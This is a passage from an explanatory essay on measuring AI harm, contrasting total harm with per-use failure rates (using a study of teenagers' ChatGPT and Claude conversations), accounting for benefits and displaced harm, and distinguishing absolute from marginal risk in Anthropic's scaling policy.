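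Usage accounts for all of that gap. The study assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%, which alone would produce a 20-fold difference. The gap is only 14-fold because Claude's weighted harm per conversation works out to about 40% higher. If all the ChatGPT users in the study moved to Claude, its estimate of total harm would rise. The total is a good reason for OpenAI to work on this problem first, since an improvement there would reach the most teenagers. It is a bad reason for a parent to prefer Claude. (The estimates describe possible harm and not actual injuries, and a language model did the grading, with 77% agreement with an expert on a sample of 30.)

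The total amount of harm also leaves out benefits. Some of those teenagers would otherwise have talked to nobody, and a mediocre answer may be better for them than none. A model that helps doctors with 50 million cases may cause 500 errors and prevent 50,000, but people who count only the errors it causes would want to withdraw it.

A model's net effect on total harm also depends on how much harm it displaces. In the example at the start of this section, the new model causes 2,500 units of harm a year. If people would otherwise have given the same 50 million tasks to the old model, it would have failed 5,000 times and caused at least 5,000 units, so the new model at least halves the harm. If nobody would have done the tasks without the new model, all 2,500 units are additional. Similarly, driverless taxi crashes replace crashes by human drivers only to the extent that driverless trips replace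 human-driven ones.

Anthropic's scaling policy distinguishes between absolute risk, which is all the risk a model poses, and marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk from those other companies already offer. thezvi describes the policy as calling for risk reports that are candid about absolute risk even when marginal risk is small. This is a sensible precaution, because if ten companies each release a dangerous model, each can point to the other nine and claim a marginal risk near zero while the total risk is high. Marginal risk is the right measure for the effect of one company's decision, but a government that can set rules for all ten should use absolute risk.

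Finally, total harm is weak evidence of whether a safety method worked. The new model's developer cut the failure rate by 90%, but total harm still rose 25-fold because use and severity grew. Without the improvement it would have risen 250-fold, to 25,000 units. Conversely, if half of a model's customers left for a competitor, its total harm would fall by about half with no change to the model. To measure the method's effect, researchers have to hold exposure and severity fixed, compare failure rates on the same tasks, and check that the model can still do those tasks.
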